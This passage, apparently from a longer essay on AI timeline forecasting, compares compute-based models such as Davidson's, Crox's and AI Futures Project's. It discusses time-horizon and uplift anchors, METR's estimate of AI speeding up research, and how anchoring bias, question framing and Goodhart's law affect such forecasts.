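| Faster growth only | late 2034 | 2033 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 | 2038 |
| Both changes | late 2028 | 2029 |

In Davidson's model, the lower requirement alone moves the date by about eight years, and faster growth alone moves it by about five. Together they move it by about 11 years, so the two effects partly overlap. If we average over the two orders of making the changes, the requirement accounts for about seven of the 11 years and growth for about four.

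In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander cites Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model to support his view that growth was the decisive error. He writes that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but it gives late 2034 with Epoch AI's growth figures alone. The 2030 date is Crox's average over several scenarios, all of which also use a much lower requirement. Crox attributed about half of the change to growth.

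The basic equation supports Alexander better, since the growth correction shifts its forecast by 14 years and the requirement correction by only nine. In Davidson's model the requirement correction matters more, because a lower requirement also raises growth. The share of tasks that AI can do in his model depends on how close its compute is to the requirement. If the requirement falls by nearly 4 OOM, existing AI can already do some of the tasks, so investors increase spending earlier and AI starts helping with research earlier.

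Faster growth, by contrast, is limited because the model caps the largest training run at 10% of the available compute. With the original settings, the run reaches this cap around 2029, after which physical compute grows only about 25% a year. A faster start presumably brings the cap forward, which weakens its effect, much as Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress weakened the effect of a faster rate. Crox's test therefore shows that which of the two errors is larger can depend on the model, even when the corrections are identical, but it doesn't settle which was larger in general.

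### A requirement inferred from 2.5% automation

Crox based the lower requirement on a guess about existing models, not on a new study of brains or training. The guess was that the best AI of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 100% takes 6 OOM, and going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over 5. Starting from the 10^27 FLOP of existing models, that gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

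Crox acknowledged that the evidence for 2.5% was thin. METR had found that the models of mid-2024 could do tasks at about the level of a good researcher working for 30 minutes, and that by November 2024 newer models matched four hours of human work on a set of research engineering problems. Neither result converts into a share of all research work. Crox also considered what AI companies would pay. If AI does about 1% of a researcher's job, a company should be willing to spend roughly $500 a month on it per researcher, and he thought the true figure was probably higher. The compute of the existing models was also partly a guess. The developers of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not published it, so he used their prices as a rough guide to the models' size.

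An error in the 2.5% share, however, has a fairly small effect. If the true share were 1%, the requirement would rise only to about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. In his conservative scenario, Crox combined a 1% share with a gap of 8 OOM instead of 6, which raised the requirement to 10^35 FLOP, 500 times his central figure. The share accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the gap for a factor of 200.

The distance between a little automation and full automation therefore decides Crox's requirement, and he took that distance from Davidson's judgement. Researchers could in principle measure how much of their own work AI does today, but not how much compute the rest will take until AI has done a good deal of it. Crox's method still improves on a biological anchor in one respect, because the distance left to guess shrinks as AI automates more.

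Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from scaling laws, the measured rate at which language models' prediction errors fall as training compute grows, rather than from brains or automation shares. It estimates the compute needed to train a model whose writing a judge could tell from a person's only after reading a text of some chosen length. That length is inversely proportional to the avoidable part of the prediction error, which in DeepMind's 2022 scaling law falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Choosing a text ten times as long therefore raises the compute requirement by 6.5 OOM, almost as much as going from Cotra's short horizon to her long one. Scaling laws are among the best-measured regularities in AI, but choosing the length means judging how well a machine must imitate people before it can replace them. GATE, a later Epoch AI model, adds economic feedback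 similar to Davidson's and still takes the compute needed for full automation as an input.

### Task length as the anchor

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the scenario's first major milestone, a "superhuman coder", would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do all the coding involved in AI research. The developer must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies for every human engineer it employs, each 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

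Their first method replaces the compute requirement with a required time horizon. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take people 15 minutes with an 80% success rate. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about ten years on tasks like METR's, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic estimated 1.5 months. Both assumed that the time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. In METR's data, the doubling time was seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the second figure came from only a few models.

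They then had to decide whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 10% to a slowdown, and 45% to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He argued that growth could accelerate because, for people, the step from a one-month task to a two-month task seems smaller than the step from one day to two. An AI that could match people on tasks of any length would also have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. After further adjustments, including four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, both men had a median of 2027.

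In June 2025, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, challenged the accelerating curve and the model's insensitivity to its starting values. titotal is a computational physicist who writes under that name. The problem follows from the 10% rule. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The total never exceeds 10T, however large n is. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. Most of the possible starting points and requirements then lead to nearly the same date, as the following waits from March 2025 show. These waits leave out the model's other adjustments and count 2,000 working hours as a year.

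| Inputs | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes now, 10 years required | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 seconds now, 10 years required | 41 months | 100 months |
| 15 nanoseconds now, 10 years required | 45 months | 234 months |
| 15 minutes now, 1.5 months required | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes now, 10 years required, first doubling takes 9 months | 74 months | 147 months |

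In this half of the forecast, an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second would become a superhuman coder eight months later than one that starts at 15 minutes. This is implausible, and it means that METR's measurement of the current time horizon has almost no influence on the result. Lifland and Jurkovic's estimates of the time horizon required for a superhuman coder differ by a factor of 80, but this difference moves the date by only about eight months.

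The wait depends instead on the doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a 5% reduction the wait is 51 months, and with a 15% reduction it is 28 months. Lifland and Jurkovic gave ranges for most of their inputs but fixed this one at 10% whenever growth accelerated. Nobody can estimate this figure well from the METR data, which barely distinguished a constant doubling time from a shrinking one.

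titotal also objected that the model's exponential option is not really exponential. Even with a constant doubling time, the model adds a speedup from AI that helps with research. This part of the code contained an error that Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed. They had meant to interpolate the speedup above the normal pace. For example, halfway between a pace of 1.1x and one of 8.5x, the code should have given 1.87x, but it gave 3.06x. The error made the median about nine months too early.

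Their second method extrapolates scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, until AI does about as well as the best people. It then adds the months needed to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made tests. The largest gap in Lifland's list, at 18 months, was the time horizon, which he calculated from the same doubling times, so this method did not provide an independent check. *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply conceded that earlier milestones such as chess had misled people in this way, but added that it had usually been clearer that AI would still be far from AGI after reaching them.

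The forecasters accepted several of titotal's criticisms. They dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, about the difference between public models and those that companies keep for themselves. They also agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not represent a typical run of the model. Lifland had already changed the model in response to other feedback, which moved his median for the first method from 2027 to 2029 and for the second from 2028 to 2030. titotal thought that the new version answered some of the objections but that most still applied.

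### Measuring the time horizon

AI Futures Project followed with a single new model in December, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It uses the time horizon to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", the level of AI at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point.

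Much of this delay disappeared within a few months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The required time horizon had fallen from three years to one, and the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. In a rough calculation where AI starts from a time horizon of five hours and every doubling takes equally long, the shorter doubling time alone saves about 15 months, the lower requirement alone about nine, and the two together about 22. The change in doubling time therefore mattered more, and forecasters can at least check the doubling time against data.

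The data have become harder to interpret, though. The LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. At four months per doubling, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than a year.

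The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a time horizon about 20 times longer for programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than for METR's set. For tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the time horizon is a half to a third as long as for METR's set. These two kinds of task differ by five or six doublings, or about two years of progress. A forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon therefore has to decide which tasks to use, and automating AI research involves both kinds.

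### From time horizon to coding speed

By August 2026, the forecasters themselves thought the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as an anchor. They did not know what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people still disagreed strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternative anchors, the revenue of the leading AI developer and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They gave uplift the most weight.

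In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

This is an improvement because the input that is hardest to measure now has the least effect on the forecast. Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x, the value in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. Present uplift matters much more, and measurements of it vary. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a present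 uplift of 4x gives a date in autumn 2027, and 1.04x gives one in spring 2030. Better experiments could narrow this range, but no experiment available in 2020 could have shown which of Cotra's anchors was right.

Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave nearly the same date. That is some evidence in their favour, but all three estimate the effective compute of an automated coder and then use the same forecast of growth in effective compute to turn that estimate into a date. If that forecast is wrong, all three dates shift together.

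Another check does not use the requirement. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, they put it at 70% to 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method assumes that the later part of the scenario is as accurate as the part that can already be graded, which is a large assumption because the later part describes an acceleration that had hardly begun.

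Their overall forecasts still differed widely. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070, 40 years after Kokotajlo's. A reader commented under the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Lifland and Kokotajlo's predictions for later milestones had not converged over the years, and one of the forecasters replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst". The forecasters share a model and most of their evidence, so the difference comes from inputs they set by judgement and adjustments they make afterwards.

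### Dates that depend on the speed of AI research

Three months later, a new measurement overtook these forecasts. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

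Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That milestone is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

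To get a new date from the old model, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those runs is February 2027. Discarding runs that contradict the evidence is sound, but the resulting date depends on combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered very unlikely in August. The date moves later if they also require a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, because this implies slower growth than in most of the remaining runs. Simpler extrapolations without the full model give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

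In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which goes further than her 2020 model did. She now works at METR but did not work on this study.

The forecast date therefore now depends mainly on the size of the speedup. Researchers can measure the speedup at least roughly, unlike the compute requirement, but METR's estimate depends heavily on how it analyses the benchmark scores. In its main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3x instead of 1.7x, not far above the 1.2x that Lifland and colleagues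 used for May.

Outsiders cannot easily settle which figure is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

The estimate allows a rough check on Crox's forecast. In Davidson's formulas, a speedup of 1.7x corresponds to automating 16% to 41% of research tasks, and a speedup of 1.3x corresponds to 8% to 23%. The true shares are probably higher, since AI progress also depends on physical compute, which AI has not yet sped up as much. In Crox's central scenario, AI could automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, so the scenario is roughly on track. His forecast of full automation in 2028 also depends on the remaining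 gap being about 4 OOM, which today's speedup cannot confirm.

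## Anchoring bias and inputs chosen to fit a conclusion

Many of the inputs to these models are judgements, such as the weights on Cotra's anchors or the time horizon an automated coder would need. A forecaster can get such an input wrong by starting from a convenient number and staying too close to it. Psychologists have studied this error, called anchoring bias, for fifty years. A forecaster can also choose inputs, perhaps without noticing, because they lead to a date that sounds sensible, and this is much harder to detect.

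### The experiments

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people given the number 10, and 45% among those given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

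In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward, but not nearly enough. A spreadsheet prevents this mistake in the arithmetic, but forecasters can still make it when they judge by feel whether the output is reasonable.

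Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring bias also makes people's ranges too narrow, because people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it. In most of the studies they cited, about 30% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. This may be part of why the superforecasters' 90% interval for the price of computation failed within about a year.

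Anchoring replicates well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), tested it on four quantities, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and found it for all four in each of 36 samples. Measured in standard deviations, the effect was larger than in the original study. But *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a LessWrong post that compares the raw estimates, found a smaller shift than the original in every case and attributed the discrepancy to how effect size was defined. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average difference between the estimates of people given high and low numbers at about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect stays large after correcting for unpublished studies.

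Numbers that are obviously irrelevant have much less influence. *Seemingly incidental anchoring* (Dogerlioglu-Demir and Koçaş, 2014) reported that numbers in the surroundings affect what consumers will pay, but a 2020 replication found only standard anchoring to be robust and no effect from incidental numbers. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020) found that a random number had no effect on how much people valued a good. The meta-analysis also reports weaker or no effects for random numbers, so the wheel of fortune is not a typical case. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found that less informative numbers have less influence, and that people who feel they know the subject are less affected. A forecaster who has read little about algorithmic progress and finds one published rate is therefore likely to anchor strongly on it.

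Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. If people adjust step by step from the starting number and stop too early, those with less time should end up closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time. People's estimates do end up too close to the starting number, but perhaps not because they stop adjusting too early.

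Staying close to a starting number can be reasonable if the number is informative. A forecaster who has only a published measurement to go on should stay close to it, as with any base rate. In the wheel experiment, any influence was an error because the number carried no information. Suppose two equally reliable studies put the halving time of the compute requirement at 16 months and 8 months. An estimate of about 11 months is reasonable. A forecaster who estimates 14 months only because they read the 16-month study first shows anchoring bias, but the same estimate would not be biased if they had good reasons to trust that study more. Choosing a biological anchor differs from both cases because it is an explicit claim that readers can dispute.

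### Cotra's halving times

Cotra's input for algorithmic progress looks like an example of anchoring bias, since she called the published halving times "anchoring points" in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes in full. She cited Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image recognition and another of about 13 months, measured over 21 years, for software that solves a standard set of optimisation problems. She also knew of Katja Grace's earlier study of six fields but had not examined it in detail. Paul Christiano, who knew its results, thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

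Cotra gave two reasons for assuming slower progress. First, the studies covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could only reduce the compute it would need indirectly, by improving things like image classifiers and language models. Second, halving the compute for the whole model might require progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and that some readers would reasonably adjust in the other direction.

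Anchoring bias would have kept her close to 16 months. Instead she settled on 24 months or more, depending on the anchor, which was a move in the wrong direction. The simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, without a cap on algorithmic progress, shows what this cost:

| Halving time of the requirement | Efficiency gain per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Cotra) | 1.4x | 2044 |
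| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7x | 2039 |
| 11 months (Cotra's adjustment reversed) | 2.2x | 2035 |
| 8 months (roughly what later studies of language models found) | 3x | 2032 |

Of the 12 years between the first date and the last, her adjustment accounts for about five, and the published figure itself for the other seven. If she had been more strongly anchored, her forecast would have been better. (With her caps in place, the date is 2048 in every row.)

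Anchoring bias could still have affected her estimate by making 16 months the number she adjusted from. She may not have thought a halving time of 8 months worth considering when the fastest published figure was 13. But an unbiased forecaster might have ignored 8 months for the same reason. Her estimate of 24 months is also near the middle of Christiano's range, so it is not an unusual reading of the evidence she had.

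The input looks like a defensible judgement, though she openly admitted that it rested on very little research. Its main weakness is that both of her reasons pointed towards slower progress. She mentioned that others might adjust the other way but didn't say why. One possible reason, which Alexander gives to explain the error, is that researchers had already found most of the easy savings on the task Hernandez and Brown measured.

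There is better evidence of a general preference for caution. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky wrote that he and Cotra both tended to move their dates in a conservative direction for "burden of proof" reasons, and that he did so more than she did. Partly for these reasons, her report treats the model's median as a rough central estimate, although she thought that other ways of reaching TAI should in principle make TAI arrive sooner.

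Forecasters can easily apply this kind of caution twice. Suppose the gap is 10 OOM and growth is 0.5 OOM per year, so the wait is 20 years. If a careful forecaster lowers growth to 0.4 OOM per year and adds 1 OOM to the requirement, the wait becomes 27.5 years. Moving the date back further because early AGI bears the burden of proof would count the same doubt again. Alexander says that Cotra's smaller errors all went in the same direction as the large one, which would fit this pattern, but her overestimate of spending on training runs in 2025 made her forecast earlier.

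A commenter on Karnofsky's reply pointed out that the burden of proof is reversed when someone has to decide what to do. People who prepare for early AGI are in a better position even if it comes late, while people who wait may be caught unprepared. Karnofsky agreed, and said he often acted as though AGI were 10 to 15 years away, even though his median for TAI was about 40 years. A forecast should still give the forecaster's actual probabilities, and caution should be applied when deciding how to act on them.

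### Does the date come first?

In an online discussion years after Cotra's report, Daniel Kokotajlo recalled that when her spreadsheet was new, he changed each input to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that if the method can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, people should admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match.

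Kokotajlo did not think this had happened. He remembered the model changing his intuitions as he worked with it, though he said it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people have a strong tendency to fit models to their intuitions, and he embraced that tendency up to a point. He saw models as tools for expressing, refining and sometimes changing intuitions.

Yudkowsky is right that readers can learn little from a date alone about how someone arrived at it. But any model with uncertain inputs, including a good one, can give different dates, so this does not show that the forecaster chose the inputs by intuition. It matters more whether the forecaster can defend each input separately, and whether evidence could later prove it wrong.

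For example, a forecaster in 2020 who wanted a date of 2030 could have gotten it from the basic equation in at least two ways. They could have kept the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP and assumed that effective compute grows 12x a year, or kept growth at 2.5x a year and lowered the requirement to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, below the median of even the lifetime anchor. By 2025 the low requirement had failed, because Grok 4's training run exceeded it even if algorithms had improved slowly, and Grok 4 was not transformative. The assumption of fast growth had held up fairly well.

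Kokotajlo's disagreements with Cotra were specific enough for this kind of test. In an old comment praising her framework, he said that her distribution for the compute requirement should be substantially lower, and that he worried the requirement might fall faster than she projected. The second point has turned out to be right, but the first is still open because nobody knows the requirement. Being right about the second point doesn't prove that he chose his inputs without a date in mind, but it is evidence that he didn't choose them only to fit one.

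A reader of Alexander's 2026 post suggested that social pressure favoured a moderate date. He thought that if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithmic progress, she would have changed something else to keep the result reasonable. He meant motivated reasoning, not deliberate deception. As evidence, he noted that her later revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it mainly to further thought and conversation, not to events.

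Alexander answered that he had considered this but had come to believe it less, because Cotra had almost no other research on algorithmic progress to choose from and most of her remaining inputs were roughly right. The reader replied that her 2022 revision contained about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she must have had other ways to reach an earlier date in 2020. This is a good answer to the claim that she had little freedom, but it does not show that she used that freedom to please anyone.

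The reader himself called the idea worryingly hard to falsify. Forecasters talk to one another and read the same news, so their dates will move together whether they respond to evidence or to pressure. Even the direction of the pressure is unclear. Another commenter recalled that many people in effective altruism, the movement Open Philanthropy belonged to, had longer timelines than Cotra in 2020, and that some of her advisers had shorter ones. A moderate date could be a compromise under pressure or an honest average. A dated record of every version of the spreadsheet would show whether Cotra changed inputs after seeing dates that looked too early or too late.

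### Thirty years away

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), which criticizes biological estimates in general, also suggests that Cotra's model had enough adjustable inputs to reach a forecast of thirty years, a number Yudkowsky called "psychologically overdetermined." He cited a law, which he credited to Charles Platt, that any forecast of strong AI puts it thirty years after the date of the forecast. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge cited the same law in a 1993 speech in which he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

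Karnofsky thought this exaggerated how well the law fits. Matthew Barnett, who had collected past forecasts, considered the law more or less confirmed by the standards of a half-joking rule. Karnofsky expected a trend line through the same data to give a wait of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. A commenter ran the regression and confirmed this. When the commenter left out predictions of dates after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the line came closer to the law, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

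Karnofsky also observed that not everyone who used Cotra's report arrived at 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people whose medians were 15 years or less.

His other argument was that "a few decades" may have been a good forecast to make over the last few decades. In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 to 2020. Most people at the time would have said it was nowhere close. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, which Karnofsky took to be Yudkowsky's own expectation, Moravec did much better than they did, and being grouped with him is not much of a criticism.

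This is a better defense of the forecasts as a group than of the method. If forecasters have real information about when AGI will arrive, their dates should stay roughly the same as the years pass. Under Platt's law, the predicted date instead moves a year later every year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2030 might turn out to be right, but only by luck if forecasters would have said "thirty years" in any year.

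Platt's law has failed since 2020. Cotra's median was 32 years away in 2020 and 18 years away in 2022. Under Platt's law her date should have moved two years later, but it moved twelve years earlier. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had medians between one and four years away for an automated coder, an earlier milestone than AGI. A fixed attraction to thirty years can't explain these changes, but social influence may have contributed, since the forecasters' dates moved along with general opinion.

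### The wording of the question

Surveys give more direct evidence that forecast dates for AGI depend on something other than beliefs about AI. Wording effects are common in all kinds of surveys. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment that asked people how much television they watch. People given a scale of longer times reported watching more than people given a scale of shorter times, apparently because they took the scale as a guide to what was normal.

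Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name, for each of 24 quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, a number that the true value had a 10% or 90% chance of falling below. They then gave the group's median answers to other people and asked for the odds that the true value was above or below each one. Consistent answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. A forecaster who names the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving may therefore give a different probability when someone else names the same year.

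Expertise does not remove the problem. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. Their combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Both questions asked what would be feasible, so slow adoption cannot explain the difference.

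This is a framing effect and not necessarily anchoring bias, since neither question supplies a starting number. A compute-based forecast therefore needs as much care in defining its target as in choosing its inputs. Cotra's 2022 revision depended heavily on a less demanding definition of TAI. She gave a reason for the change, but the survey shows how far a date can move when people only picture the same event differently.

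### What might help

Yudkowsky's essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* notes that people told to avoid anchoring still seem to do it. He recommends throwing away an implausible first guess and starting again, then thinking about a number that is clearly wrong in the other direction. A commenter describes a 2000 study in which people were less biased after they considered specific reasons why the starting number might be wrong. But participants received instructions for each question, so the study did not show that people can do this unprompted. The preregistered metastudy also found that debiasing helps, while incentives had little or no effect. To apply this advice to her input, Cotra would have written down the best case for a halving time of 8 months before settling on 24.

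A forecaster can guard against choosing inputs to fit a date by committing to them before seeing the output. Scientists similarly preregister studies by publishing their planned analysis before they collect the data. Röseler and colleagues note that preregistered studies are less open to selective reporting. The evidence comes from experiments, not AI forecasts, so the benefit for forecasting is plausible but untested.

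A strict ban on changing inputs after seeing the result would go too far, because a strange result can be a good reason to doubt an input. If a model gives an even chance of TAI by 2022 and the forecaster is confident that this is wrong, at least one input must be wrong too. The forecaster should then reconsider all the uncertain inputs, not just the one that is easiest to change. Publishing the first result alongside the revised one would let readers see how much of the final date came from the model and how much from the reaction to it. Kokotajlo could then have shown whether the inputs led to the conclusion or the reverse, instead of relying on memory.

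Another option is to have different people estimate each input without knowing what the others said or what date the model gives. Someone who estimates only the halving time has less opportunity to steer the forecast towards 2050. Averaging several estimates of the same input also reduces random error, but only to the extent that the estimates are independent. If n people each have an error with standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then:

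variance of the average = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM per year, averaging five independent estimates reduces the error to 0.07. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the error is 0.12, and adding more people cannot bring it below about 0.11.

The estimates of algorithmic progress from the early 2020s were probably closely correlated. Hernandez and Brown's measurement, Hobbhahn's best guess and the 2022 tournament's median were all halving times between 1.3 and 1.6 years, about twice as long as later studies of language models found. Estimates from several people who start from the same paper are little more informative than one careful reader's estimate. Estimators would do better to start from different evidence, such as image recognition for one and language models for another, and to write down their answers before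 comparing them.

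## Goodhart's law: when compute stops tracking capability

A forecast with unbiased inputs can still fail if training compute stops tracking capability before the forecast date. Goodhart's law describes how such relationships break down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a pattern in economic statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

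*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect narrowly, as a case where optimising a proxy for a goal breaks the statistical link between the two. The paper describes four variants, all of which can occur in compute forecasting.

### Four ways to lose the link

The regressional variant comes from noise. Anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever else raises it. Suppose a forecaster takes the largest training run of each year to represent the frontier. A run can be large because the developer is building an unusually capable model or because the developer wastes compute. Let M be the log of the compute used, G the log of the compute an efficient developer would have needed for the same model, and M − G the waste. If G and the waste are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s_G and s_W, then:

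expected G = mean of G + (M − mean of M) × s_G² / (s_G² + s_W²)

With standard deviations of 0.4 OOM for G and 0.3 OOM for the waste, the fraction is 0.64. A run ten times larger than average then has about 4.4 times as much useful compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth may be a real example. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform the best models from other developers.

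The damage noise does depends on how it is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do only mild damage. But if very large errors are common enough, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest values of the proxy. For example, if a few training runs are enormous only because something went wrong, the largest run of the year could produce a worse model than an average one.

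In the extremal variant, the proxy moves outside the range where anyone has observed its link to the target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating rather than interpolating. Sometimes the fitted curve is only an approximation whose errors grow outside the observed range. Cotra's formula for how much experience a network needs could fail this way, since she estimated it partly from networks thousands of times smaller than the ones she applied it to. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as it may have when developers adopted a new way of training.

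The causal variant occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy. Compute and capability have risen together partly because both depend on a developer's money and talent. A government that bought a huge data centre but hired no experienced researchers would probably get less capability than you would expect from the trend. In the adversarial variant, other people manipulate the proxy to serve their own goals. If a law regulates models above a FLOP threshold, developers have a reason to look for ways to get the same capability with slightly less compute.

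Cotra's forecast put no such pressure on training compute. She did not ask anyone to maximise it, and developers treat it as a cost. Extending the link between compute and capability from 10^23 FLOP to 10^34 is therefore an ordinary extrapolation, not a Goodhart effect, by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. It becomes a Goodhart effect if a developer builds ever larger models because it expects the trend to deliver results, or if a regulator limits compute, which gives people a reason to change how compute relates to capability. Without such pressure, the extrapolation fails only if that relationship happens to change.

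### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Another hundredfold increase would have taken GPT-5 to 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

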